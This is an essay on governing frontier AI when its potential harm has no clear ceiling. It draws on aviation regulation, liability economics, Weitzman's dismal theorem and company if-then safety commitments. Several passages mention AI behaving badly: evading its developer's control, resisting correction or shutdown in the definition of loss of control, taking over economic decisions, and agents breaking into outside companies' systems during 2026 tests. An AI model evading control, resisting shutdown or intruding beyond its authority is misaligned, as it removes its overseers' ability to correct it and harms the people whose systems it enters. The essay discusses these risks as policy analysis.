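# Governing AI when the potential harm has no clear ceiling: institutions that scale with risk

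## How regulation usually deals with dangerous technology

Governments regulate aircraft, medicines, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, all of which can kill people. The rules differ a great deal between industries, but legislators or regulators made many of them after something went wrong and investigators worked out why. AI governance, the mix of laws, company policies and public bodies that shapes how people build and use artificial intelligence, borrows heavily from that history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this borrowing, which includes liability limits, compulsory insurance and accident reporting from nuclear power and aviation. It describes the work on domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks.

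Other people doubt that the history applies to advanced AI. They worry that its harm may have no clear ceiling, meaning that nobody can state a credible upper limit in advance. This is a weaker claim than saying the harm would be infinite. To judge the doubt, it helps to know what the ordinary approach consists of and what has to be true for it to work.

### The accident-and-reform cycle

The Boeing 737 MAX went through most of the cycle in a little over two years. Elias (2021) laid out the sequence for the US Congress in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines and mounted them further forward, which affected its stability in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. On the aircraft that crashed, MCAS took readings from only one of two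 sensors. In October 2018, that sensor gave MCAS false data on Lion Air flight 610. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it back up, until the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Two weeks later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, ordered US airlines to adopt a procedure for pilots who encountered repeated nose-down commands. But in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft immediately, and the FAA followed three days after the crash. The worldwide fleet stayed grounded for 20 months.

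Investigators examined the certification process as well as the sensor. The FAA had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing, including the plan for the flight control computers. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened oversight of this delegation, banned undue pressure on the company staff who do the certifying, and required manufacturers to run formal safety management systems. It also repealed two provisions from 2018, the year of the first crash, that had told the FAA to streamline certification and delegate more.

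Boeing also agreed in January 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiracy to defraud the FAA, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Most of the money compensated airlines, and $500 million went into a fund for the families of the 346 people killed. A 2025 agreement added a second fund of $444.5 million, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*.

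When a technology caused harm, victims received compensation, investigators found the cause, and the rules tightened. This approach works only if society survives the loss, someone can pay for it, investigators can trace it to a cause, and people can learn from it before the next one.

Aviation regulation takes for granted that society will survive an accident and can learn from it. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error is unworkable for disasters that would end humanity or permanently and drastically cut its potential, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". By his definition, this applies only to a narrow class of outcomes. A disaster that killed ten thousand people would be appalling, but many institutions would survive to respond to it.

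Making companies pay for the harm they cause compensates victims and gives companies a reason to take care. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, pointed out that a company has less reason to prevent harm if it could not pay for it in full. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Boeing could pay $2.5 billion, but the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI developers are in a different position, since they do not bear the cost of harm that spreads thinly across a whole society.

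Shavell's analysis also covers the chance that an injurer is never sued, which can happen when harm is hard to trace to whoever caused it. Flight data from the two crashes linked them to one piece of software, but many disasters have causes that are harder to trace. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system because a levee had broken. The essay argues that repairing the levee dealt with only part of the cause, because hollowed-out public services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths.

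Learning from accidents takes time. The lesson drawn from the first 737 MAX crash was incomplete, and a second crash followed within five months. But every aircraft of the type shared the flaw, so a single redesign could fix the fleet. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes slower learning of the same kind. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators made them clean the cars up. The article calls the result a success, provided the environment does not suffer a sudden collapse or irreversible change in the meantime.

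None of this shows that institutions will fail with AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the record of aviation, nuclear energy and medicine is a substantial reason to be cautious about predictions of catastrophe. It adds that past adaptation shows that improvement is possible, but not that the safeguards in a particular case will be good enough. That seems right, because the record comes from technologies that at least roughly met the four conditions.

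### Rules before harm and rules after it

Economists divide safety policy by its timing. Ex ante rules, such as safety standards, permits and compulsory tests, apply before harm occurs. Ex post rules, mainly liability (the duty to pay damages), apply afterwards. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give two easy cases. When someone fells a tree in a garden, the threat of a lawsuit is cheaper than a system of permits, but for air pollution, regulation is cheaper than having every victim sue every factory. Most dangerous products are subject to both kinds of rule. For example, a drug company must test a new medicine before the regulator licenses it, and remains liable afterwards if the medicine injures people.

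In their model, a company takes an amount of precaution x, which costs C(x) and leaves expected accident losses of A(x). The best level for society minimises C(x) + A(x), and at that level one more dollar of precaution saves one dollar of expected harm. But under a negligence rule, the company pays for accident losses only if a court finds that it took too little care. It therefore minimises C(x) + R(x)A(x), where R(x) is the probability of that finding.

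Since the company cannot be sure what standard the court will apply, it may take too much care or too little. The uncertainty is greatest with a new technology, and Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example. A standard set ex ante, before any harm occurs, can correct the error. Because the threat of a lawsuit already leads the company to take some care, the efficient standard is less strict than it would be without that threat.

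This last result has an exception when there is no chance of a judgment against the company. R(x) is then zero, and the company weighs only the cost of precaution. The regulator has to set the ex ante standard at the full social optimum, because the company has no other incentive to reach it. This exception matters little for ordinary products, but something close to it is normal for a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible or that nobody can trace. Precaution then depends on the rules in place beforehand.

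An ex ante rule needs a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that brings a stated duty or power into force once something meets it. In American aviation, according to Elias, the strict rules for transport aeroplanes begin above a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds, or at 20 seats. AI laws often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. They use it to identify frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Training compute is a rougher guide to what a model can do than weight and seats are to how many people a crash can kill, which they indicate fairly well.

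A trigger also needs a response. In AI policy, this is usually safeguards, measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse, protection against theft, or limits on its use.

### The Collingridge dilemma

When accidents are too harmful to learn from, regulators have reason to act earlier, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why this is hard. While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Companies have invested in the technology, customers have rearranged their lives around it, and both will resist change.

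Regulation has succeeded in the past, which would be impossible if the dilemma were literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks* offers a more useful version that separates how much people know about a technology's dangers from how much control they have over it. Regulators do well when at least one of the two, knowledge or control, is good. A new factory may use unfamiliar machinery but emit familiar pollutants, so regulators understand the danger from the start. The dangers of nuclear power are less well understood, because serious accidents are rare and their causes tangled. But control is strong because there are few plants, skilled organisations run them, engineers build in layers of backup, and hardly anyone opposes strict rules in principle. In the early 1970s, biologists' first experiments in recombining DNA raised fears that nobody could quantify. Scientists paused the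 work, assessed the risk and resumed under tighter laboratory rules.

According to the article, a low death toll over a few decades may reflect good management or good luck. The two are hard to tell apart where rare extreme events account for most of the expected loss (a "fat tail", in statistical terms).

It also describes technologies for which both answers are bad. One group, in which the article includes artificial intelligence, consists of diffuse, weakly defined capabilities whose dangers depend on how people use them. That still looks fair for AI as a whole, but frontier models are a partial exception. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) points out that the most powerful systems are few and that developers train them on billion-dollar supercomputers. Frontier AI therefore resembles nuclear power during production, when there are only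 a handful of sites to watch, but control is much weaker once a model is in general use, as it is with software.

Collingridge advised keeping options open and decisions easy to reverse. He preferred many small units of production to a few enormous ones, since society loses little by abandoning a small unit. Frontier AI fits this advice badly because its development is concentrated in a few large developers. This makes them easy to find, but it also means that society would lose a lot by stopping any one of them.

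### The harms that AI laws and policies list

AI can cause many kinds of harm, including discrimination and misinformation, but the rules for frontier models concentrate on a few severe ones. California's SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident involving a frontier model could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. The ways a model could cause such an incident include helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar list. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,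 developers must always assess the risks from those four types of weapon, offensive cyber capability, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Loss of control, the least familiar item, means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people cannot correct it or shut it down. Bengio and colleagues say this could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, though they acknowledge that there is no consensus about how such risks arise.

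Company safety policies commonly also cover AI that speeds up AI research. The concern is that it could shorten the time between generations of models, leaving less time to learn from mistakes, even though it harms nobody directly.

The Californian definition of a catastrophe sets a minimum number of victims, so it puts an incident with 51 victims in the same category as one with 51 million. Each of the two 737 MAX crashes killed three times as many people as the definition requires.

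### Where things stood in December 2026

By December 2026 there were binding rules for frontier models, but they were new and emphasised disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires the largest developers to produce safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents it as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. The European code goes further by requiring developers to keep assessing and reducing each risk until it reaches an acceptable level. Neither requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before training a model. California's legislators also warned in SB 53's findings (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025) that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. While these rules were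 still new, AI agents broke into outside companies' computer systems during tests that year.

Proposals for doing better fall into four broad groups, and many people support more than one. Capability thresholds, set by company policy or law, require stated safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Bengio and colleagues want these requirements to tighten automatically if progress is fast and relax if it slows. Prior approval would make developers show that a model is safe enough before they train or release it. Liability, usually with compulsory insurance, would make developers pay for the harm they cause, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cautions that insurance can reduce accidents but not deliberate attacks. Resilience means strengthening what AI might damage, from computer networks to public health, and delaying special controls on AI until there is better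 evidence that they are necessary.

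## The argument that the harm has no ceiling

Legislators can reasonably wait to learn from accidents when they have a fair idea of how bad an accident could be. People who argue for acting earlier on AI often start from the claim that nobody has a fair idea of how bad an AI accident could be. But when people say that AI's potential harm has no ceiling, they may mean any of four things, which need very different evidence.

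### Four claims about the ceiling

The most extreme claim is that the expected loss is infinite. An expected loss is an average that weights each possible loss by its probability. It can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite, provided the probability of a loss falls slowly enough as its size grows.

The phrase "no clear ceiling" stands for a more modest claim: a limit may exist, but nobody can state it with confidence.

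Some people mean instead that the loss would be more than those responsible could pay, which can be true even when everyone knows how large the loss would be. A company with $5 billion that causes $50 billion of damage is judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. Kolt's point about costs that AI developers do not bear also applies to costs that fall on people who do not exist yet. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh points out that future generations cannot buy insurance against extinction or sue anyone for causing it.

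Leigh's main argument rests on a different claim, that the loss would be irreversible. He describes society's welfare as a sum over time of people's wellbeing, multiplied by a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Wellbeing drops in a war or a depression and later recovers, but after an extinction the survival term stays at 0. But an irreversible loss need not be large or hard to value. Insurers can put a price on a painting, for example, even though it can't be replaced if it burns.

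The economists who have studied extreme risks rely on different claims from this list. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derived an infinite expected value, but his conclusion needs only the claim that nobody can state a limit. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts a finite price on human lives and multiplies it by a probability, so he needs neither claim. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also treat extinction as a finite but permanent loss.

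### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, developed his argument in the context of climate change. When economists studying climate policy accounted for uncertainty at all, they generally used distributions in which extreme outcomes are so rare that ignoring them makes little difference. He asked what happens when the analyst has to infer the distribution from limited evidence.

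Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage, with consumption today set to 1. Let Y be the logarithm of C, so that a large negative Y means a catastrophic fall in consumption. The analyst knows the average of Y but not its spread, s, and estimates s from n observations. The analyst also starts with a belief about s, which Weitzman writes as proportional to s^−k. A higher k means more initial confidence that s is not large.

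The observations provide a good deal of information about ordinary outcomes, but extreme outcomes are rare by definition, so even a large sample may contain none. If Y followed a normal distribution and the analyst knew s, very large falls would have a negligible probability. An analyst who does not know s has to average over all the values it might take, including large ones. This averaging turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution, in which the probability density at a fall of size |Y| shrinks only in proportion to |Y|^−(n+k).

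That is a fat tail. According to *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), American share prices also have one. Their largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, but a bell curve with the same average and spread would put the largest at around 16%.

The theorem also depends on how much an extra unit of consumption is worth to people who have very little. Economists often assume that it is worth C^−η to someone consuming C, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit becomes 10,000 times as valuable when consumption drops to 1% of today's level. In terms of Y, this value is e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls.

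Weitzman then calculated how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one more unit in the future. Apart from a discount factor, the answer is the average of e^(−ηY) over the distribution of Y. As the falls get larger, their probability shrinks like a power of |Y| while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the decline in probability, so the average is infinite. More data raises n, so this happens only at larger falls, but the average remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

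The infinity comes from very large values of |Y|, as an example shows. Take n + k = 10 and η = 2, and multiply |Y|^−10 by e^(2|Y|). When |Y| is 1, consumption is 37% of today's level and the product is about 7. When |Y| is 5, consumption is below 1% of today's level and the product is only 0.002. The tail would look safe to ignore if the calculation stopped there, but when |Y| is 20, the product is about 23,000 and still rising. Consumption is then two billionths of today's level, and everyone would have died long before it fell that far.

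Weitzman therefore set a floor on consumption, at the level below which people die. The floor depends on a parameter, λ, which measures how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of its own end. For one person's life, studies suggest that λ is very roughly 100 times a year's consumption. For civilisation it is presumably much higher, but nobody knows by how much. The floor makes the average finite. The "dismal theorem" is that, for any given amount of data, this average grows without limit as λ increases.

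This makes the result very sensitive to λ. When η is 2, Weitzman's assumptions imply that a society facing a catastrophe with probability q should be willing to give up a fraction qλ/(1 + qλ) of its consumption to avoid it. In his example, q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, which gives 83%. With the same q, a λ of 100 would give 33%, and a λ of 10,000 would give 98%. Nobody can base a budget on this figure, because it changes so much with λ, which can't be measured.

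Weitzman argued that analysts can remove the infinity by capping the loss or cutting off the tail, but this does not solve the problem because the answer then depends on where they set the cap or cutoff. He thought the only legitimate solution was strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

That knowledge exists for some risks. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so n, in Weitzman's terms, is high. He argued that k is fairly high for genetically modified crops, because an enormous number of mutations have already occurred in nature and the successful ones are already in the wild. He thought both n and k were low for climate change. He listed "runaway computer systems" among the other possible catastrophes, but his intuition in 2009 was that none of these was nearly as critical as the climate. Advanced AI now looks like a better candidate by his criteria,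 because nobody has seen an AI system that is more capable than people take over an economy, and there is no accepted theory of what would happen if one did.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agreed that extreme events can dominate a decision, but argued in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem depends on several strong assumptions.

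One condition is that the tail must be fat enough for people's level of risk aversion. Nordhaus used a simpler model in which falls in consumption follow a power law with exponent b. The average value of an extra unit of consumption is then infinite only if risk aversion is at least 1 + b, so a fat tail alone is not enough.

He estimated b from output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Severe declines were fairly common, and falls of more than half occurred in 1.1% of country-years. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the data and the cut-off. If b is 3, the theorem applies only if risk aversion is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. The data are decent evidence about wars and commodity crashes, but much weaker evidence about a disaster that strikes everywhere at once, because each of these countries had a working outside world to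 trade with or ask for aid.

The theorem also requires wellbeing to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought this was unrealistic. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original assumptions, society should pay whether the probability of a collision is one in ten billion or one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, much as people treat their own deaths when they accept small risks to their lives.

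Finally, the uncertain quantity must have no upper limit. Nordhaus estimated from 400,000 years of ice-core data that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C, a limit that would rule out the infinite result. Weitzman had already considered this kind of reply. He wrote that even if physics did cap the temperature, nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do, which leaves the loss "essentially unbounded for practical purposes".

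Nordhaus and Weitzman were partly arguing about different claims. Nordhaus gave good reasons to doubt that the expected loss is infinite. But Weitzman concluded that nobody can say where the limit is, and most of Nordhaus's objections don't refute that.

Nordhaus's other objection matters more for AI policy. Weitzman's model contains no policies, so it describes how bad the situation is but not what anyone could do about it. A decision depends on the difference a policy makes. If asteroids threaten an unlimited loss but no available policy could prevent the worst collisions, those collisions are irrelevant to the choice. Similarly, an AI company deciding whether to add a safeguard needs to know how much the safeguard would reduce the risk, which can't be worked out from the size of the worst case.

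### How much the ceiling matters: a worked example

Nordhaus distinguished problems in which the best policy stops changing much as the analyst includes rarer events from those in which it never does. His example was a building code for an earthquake zone. If planners consider only the worst earthquake in a century, they might ban building within 100 metres of the fault. Usually, considering rarer earthquakes changes this distance only a little. Under the conditions of the dismal theorem, the distance would keep growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and there would be no best policy.

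A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates for AI, shows what separates the two cases. Suppose that an accident causes a loss, D, of at least $1 billion, and that the probability that D exceeds x billion dollars is x^−a. A smaller a means a fatter tail. If the loss is capped at L billion dollars, the expected loss in billions is 1 + (L^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a), for any a other than 1.

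| Exponent a | Expected loss, capped at $1 trillion | Expected loss, capped at $1 quadrillion | Expected loss, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $16bn | $75bn | Infinite |
| 1.2 | $4.7bn | $5.7bn | $6bn |
| 2 | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn |

When a is 2, the cap hardly matters, so an analyst can get a good answer without knowing where to set it. When a is 0.8, raising the cap a thousandfold makes the expected loss almost five times as large. Raising the cap another thousandfold, to $1 quintillion, would bring the expected loss to about $310 billion, so the result depends largely on the analyst's guess about the cap. Weitzman described this problem, and here it arises without any assumptions about how people value consumption.

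The dividing line is at a = 1, and it takes a lot of data to tell which side a risk is on. With 20 past accidents, the standard error of an estimate of a is more than a fifth of the estimate. An estimate of 1 would therefore be compatible with both 0.8, where the expected loss is infinite, and 1.2, where it is $6 billion. There are no past cases of the worst harms from AI from which to estimate a.

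### Why the argument cannot set a trigger

An enormous possible loss may seem to justify strict rules. In a simple cost-benefit test, a measure is worth taking if the probability that it averts a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the measure's cost. A $10 billion measure passes if it has more than a 1% chance of averting a $1 trillion loss, or more than a 0.001% chance of averting a $1 quadrillion loss.

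If the potential harm has no ceiling, action is easier to justify, but it is harder to decide when to act. Suppose a $10 billion safeguard would have a 2% chance of averting disaster if applied to a company's newest model, and a 0.002% chance if applied to a much weaker one. With $1 trillion at stake, the expected benefit is $20 billion for the new model and $20 million for the weak one, so the safeguard is worth its cost only for the new model. With $1 quadrillion at stake, it is worth its cost for both, even though one model is a thousand times as dangerous as the other. As the potential loss grows further, the same calculation justifies the safeguard for almost any model to which someone can attach a non-zero probability of disaster.

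A trigger is supposed to separate these two models. The size of the worst case is the same for both, so the trigger has to depend on something that differs between them, such as what each model can do or how well its developer can control it.

Very large stakes also magnify small mistakes about whether a measure helps. Research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or start it, as Phillips-Robins points out, and missile defences might make a nuclear war less deadly or more likely. An AI safeguard could also backfire, for example by pushing development towards less careful companies. If $1 quadrillion is at stake, a 0.001% chance that a safeguard causes the disaster cancels $10 billion of its benefits.

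The argument still has uses. When several measures would reduce the risk of the same disaster, an analyst can rank them by how much risk each removes per dollar. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies the benefit of every measure equally. Large stakes are also a good reason to pay for better information about the probabilities. But people who want strict rules for a particular model need evidence about that model.

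### What finite losses can justify

The case for spending a lot on AI safety does not depend on the potential loss being unlimited. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that AI could kill everyone and asks how much people should spend to make this less likely, counting only the lives of people alive today.

He starts from the value of about $10 million that American government agencies place on one life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person of around $85,000. He compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to forgo nearly 4% of GDP.

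Willingness to pay is not enough to justify spending, because the money also has to work. In Jones's model, spending x per person changes the probability of extinction to:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, N is the population, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives once, after ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones also assumes risk aversion of 2 and discounts the future by about 1% a year. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

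The best amount to spend changes a lot with the assumptions. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population. Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including an initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

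Those zeros are a strength of the model. Because the loss is finite, a risk can be too small or too hard to reduce to be worth any money, which an argument from unlimited loss doesn't allow. With the other baseline values unchanged, Jones's approximation puts the threshold for spending anything at an initial risk of about a third of 1%.

The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. Jones has no data on this, so he tries a wide range of values. He also doesn't say what the money would buy, and it is hard to imagine AI safety research absorbing 15.8% of American GDP next year. His results are better evidence that current spending is too low than that any particular figure is right. Jones also assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and does not address whether anyone should.

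Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who can choose between two worlds. In the first, there is no transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the second, such AI takes over the main economic and political decisions, and growth could reach 30% a year, but humanity might die out.

In Growiec and Prettner's base case, with risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would agree only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. For comparison, they break the probability of doom into four uncertain steps: whether such AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals conflict with human interests from the start, and whether initially good goals later go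 wrong beyond correction. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance would put the overall probability of doom at 19%.

The tolerable risk is so low because, with risk aversion above 1, wellbeing has a maximum no matter how much people consume. In the model, people in rich countries are already close to this maximum, so even very rapid growth adds little, while extinction takes away everything. The result depends on how close to the maximum people are today. The published figures imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than extinction, which seems far too high. If the ratio were 100, the same formulas would give a tolerable risk of about 6%, which is still lower than many estimates of the danger but more than 20 times the headline figure.

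Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people should pay to remove the risk. Even with lower risk aversion, which makes growth more attractive, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption in every future year. They argue that giving up at least 10% of consumption would be justified even under the estimate of AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of doom below 0.01%. This comparison is misleading because their calculation starts after AI has taken over, which is very unlikely under LeCun's estimate. The risk they use for this comparison is about 2%, at least 200 times his figure.

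### Is extinction itself a ceiling?

One objection to the idea of unlimited harm is that humanity can die out only once, so extinction limits how bad things can get. Phillips-Robins makes this objection to the dismal theorem and argues that treating extinction as infinitely bad is implausible, since people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things they value.

This is a good objection to the claim that the expected loss is infinite, but a much weaker one to the claim that nobody can state a limit. Everyone dying is a clear physical limit, but a cost-benefit test needs a limit in dollars or some other common unit, and estimates of that vary widely. Phillips-Robins cites a minimum of $600 trillion from the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. Valuing each of 8 billion people at the American figure of $10 million gives $80 quadrillion, over 130 times as much. To pass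 the test, a $10 billion measure would need about a 1 in 60,000 chance of preventing extinction under the first figure, and 1 in 8 million under the second.

Neither figure necessarily includes the people who would have lived later. Whether to count them is an ethical question. On the total view, preventing happy future lives is a loss. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for the people who die but does not harm people who never exist. The Australian Treasury lecture cites an estimate that future people could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one. Discounting can shrink the weight given to those future lives to almost nothing. At 5% a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

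So extinction is a ceiling, but its height depends on ethical choices that evidence about AI won't settle. A regulator can avoid most of the difficulty by not counting future generations, as Jones does. If a measure is worthwhile without them, counting them would only strengthen the case, at least for anyone who expects their lives to be worth living.

### Could the benefits be unlimited too?

Advanced AI might also cure diseases and make people vastly richer. If its harm has no ceiling, its benefits might not have one either, and an argument based only on the harm is one-sided.

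Growiec and Prettner show how much the acceptable risk of extinction depends on whether wellbeing has a maximum. If risk aversion is exactly 1, wellbeing rises with consumption without limit, and the planner who would accept a 0.28% risk in the base case would accept about 45%. With risk aversion of 0.7, growth of 30% a year produces infinite wellbeing. This distorts the decision as badly as an infinite loss would, because the planner would build the AI at any risk short of certain extinction.

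There are reasons to doubt that the benefits are unlimited. Most of the estimates that Growiec and Prettner cite put risk aversion above 1, where extra consumption matters less and less. Benefits that keep growing with consumption are also hard to imagine, since growth of 30% a year for a century would multiply consumption about 250 billion times. Longer lives are a more serious consideration, because they lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

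But Growiec and Prettner compare building AI with never building it, and few of the rules under discussion would be permanent bans. If a rule delays a model by a year while its developer improves the safeguards, society loses a year of the benefits, whereas extinction would eliminate all of them. A short delay can therefore be justified even when the benefits are very large, provided that it reduces the risk and does not last indefinitely. The calculation should also count the people who would die during that year of a disease the model could have helped cure.

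### How agencies should analyse such risks

Government agencies would make many of these judgments. American agencies assess the costs and benefits of major regulations using Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. In 2022, Phillips-Robins complained that agencies tend to ignore catastrophic risks and had published no cost-benefit assessment of regulating dangerous AI or of preventing pandemics.

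Some economists think that nobody can put meaningful probabilities on events like these. Phillips-Robins replies that officials cannot avoid doing so. An official who decides to do nothing about a risk has in effect bet that acting is not worth it, and writing down the probability at least lets other people criticise it.

The main alternative to cost-benefit analysis is a precautionary rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. The rule would reject the drug. It would also be little help in a pandemic, because every option leaves some chance of the worst outcome. Narrower versions exist, including an anti-catastrophe principle that applies only to the gravest risks, but officials still need a way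 to decide which risks qualify.

Cost-benefit analysis has the opposite weakness, since a tiny probability of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. An agency might abandon a programme that would almost certainly save thousands of people from air pollution in favour of one with a minute chance of preventing extinction. Phillips-Robins suggests that officials should become more sceptical as the claimed benefits get larger. A claim that a policy will save ten lives is easy to believe, but a claim that it will save billions may mean that the analysis has gone wrong. If the probability falls faster than the claimed benefit rises, extreme claims no longer dominate the analysis. In the worked example, this happens when a is greater than 1. People disagree about whether the probability falls that fast for AI, so officials cannot assume that it does.

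Phillips-Robins made three proposals to deal with these problems. An amendment to Circular A-4 would direct agencies to use numerical cost-benefit analysis that accounts for fat tails when assessing catastrophic risks, and to give a separate justification in words when the result depends on a very small probability of a very large effect. A set of non-binding principles would cover decisions other than formal regulations and discourage agencies from dismissing a risk only because its probability falls below an arbitrary cut-off. An executive order would require each relevant agency to report every year on the catastrophic risks in its area, with expert estimates of their probability and size, the uncertainties, and proposals for reducing the risks.

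The written justification is a sensible check on calculations like Weitzman's, where the choice of one parameter that nobody can measure changes the answer from 33% of consumption to 98%. But it relies heavily on the reader's judgment, and an agency could use it to approve a rule it already wanted or block one it disliked. The annual reports would be more useful for setting triggers, since agencies would have to say how likely they think a disaster is and why. The reports would also show how little experts agree. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner collected for AI run from below 0.01%, which would justify spending nothing in Jones's baseline model, to above 95%.

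## The case for safeguards that tighten as capabilities grow: company policies

A trigger for strict safeguards has to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, most directly by looking at what each model can do. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have written safety policies around if-then commitments. A company promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon.

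Companies adopted these policies voluntarily. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require published frameworks of this kind, but each company still largely chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

### Why make the promise in advance

Under an if-then commitment, a company whose models are far below the danger threshold has to keep testing them but can otherwise carry on. If the threshold is set correctly, the company pays for expensive safeguards only on models dangerous enough to justify them.

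The commitment also lets people agree on safeguards even if they disagree about when those safeguards will be needed. Suppose one adviser expects a model within a year that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and another thinks this is decades away. They will probably disagree about restricting today's models. But both can accept that nobody should sell a model with that ability without safeguards, and the sceptic expects the promise to impose almost no burden.

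Finally, it gives people time to prepare. Filters against misuse and protection against theft take months or years to build, and a company that has specified them in advance knows what to work on. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reported that its policy had this effect. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic also hoped that other companies would copy the idea, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks.

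The same features also weaken the approach. A company can easily promise safeguards while the condition that triggers them is remote. Keeping the promise becomes hard only when a valuable model approaches the threshold, which is also when the company has the most reason to revise the promise. People who agreed on a condition may still disagree about whether a model has met it.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

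A commitment starts with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm, and how. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, describes people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, using a model to make and release a chemical or biological weapon. The capability threshold is the point at which a model could significantly help them do this.

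Nobody can observe that point directly, so the company needs a proxy test, such as a set of questions about virology or a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model. The company also needs a safety margin between the test result that prompts it to act and the threshold itself.

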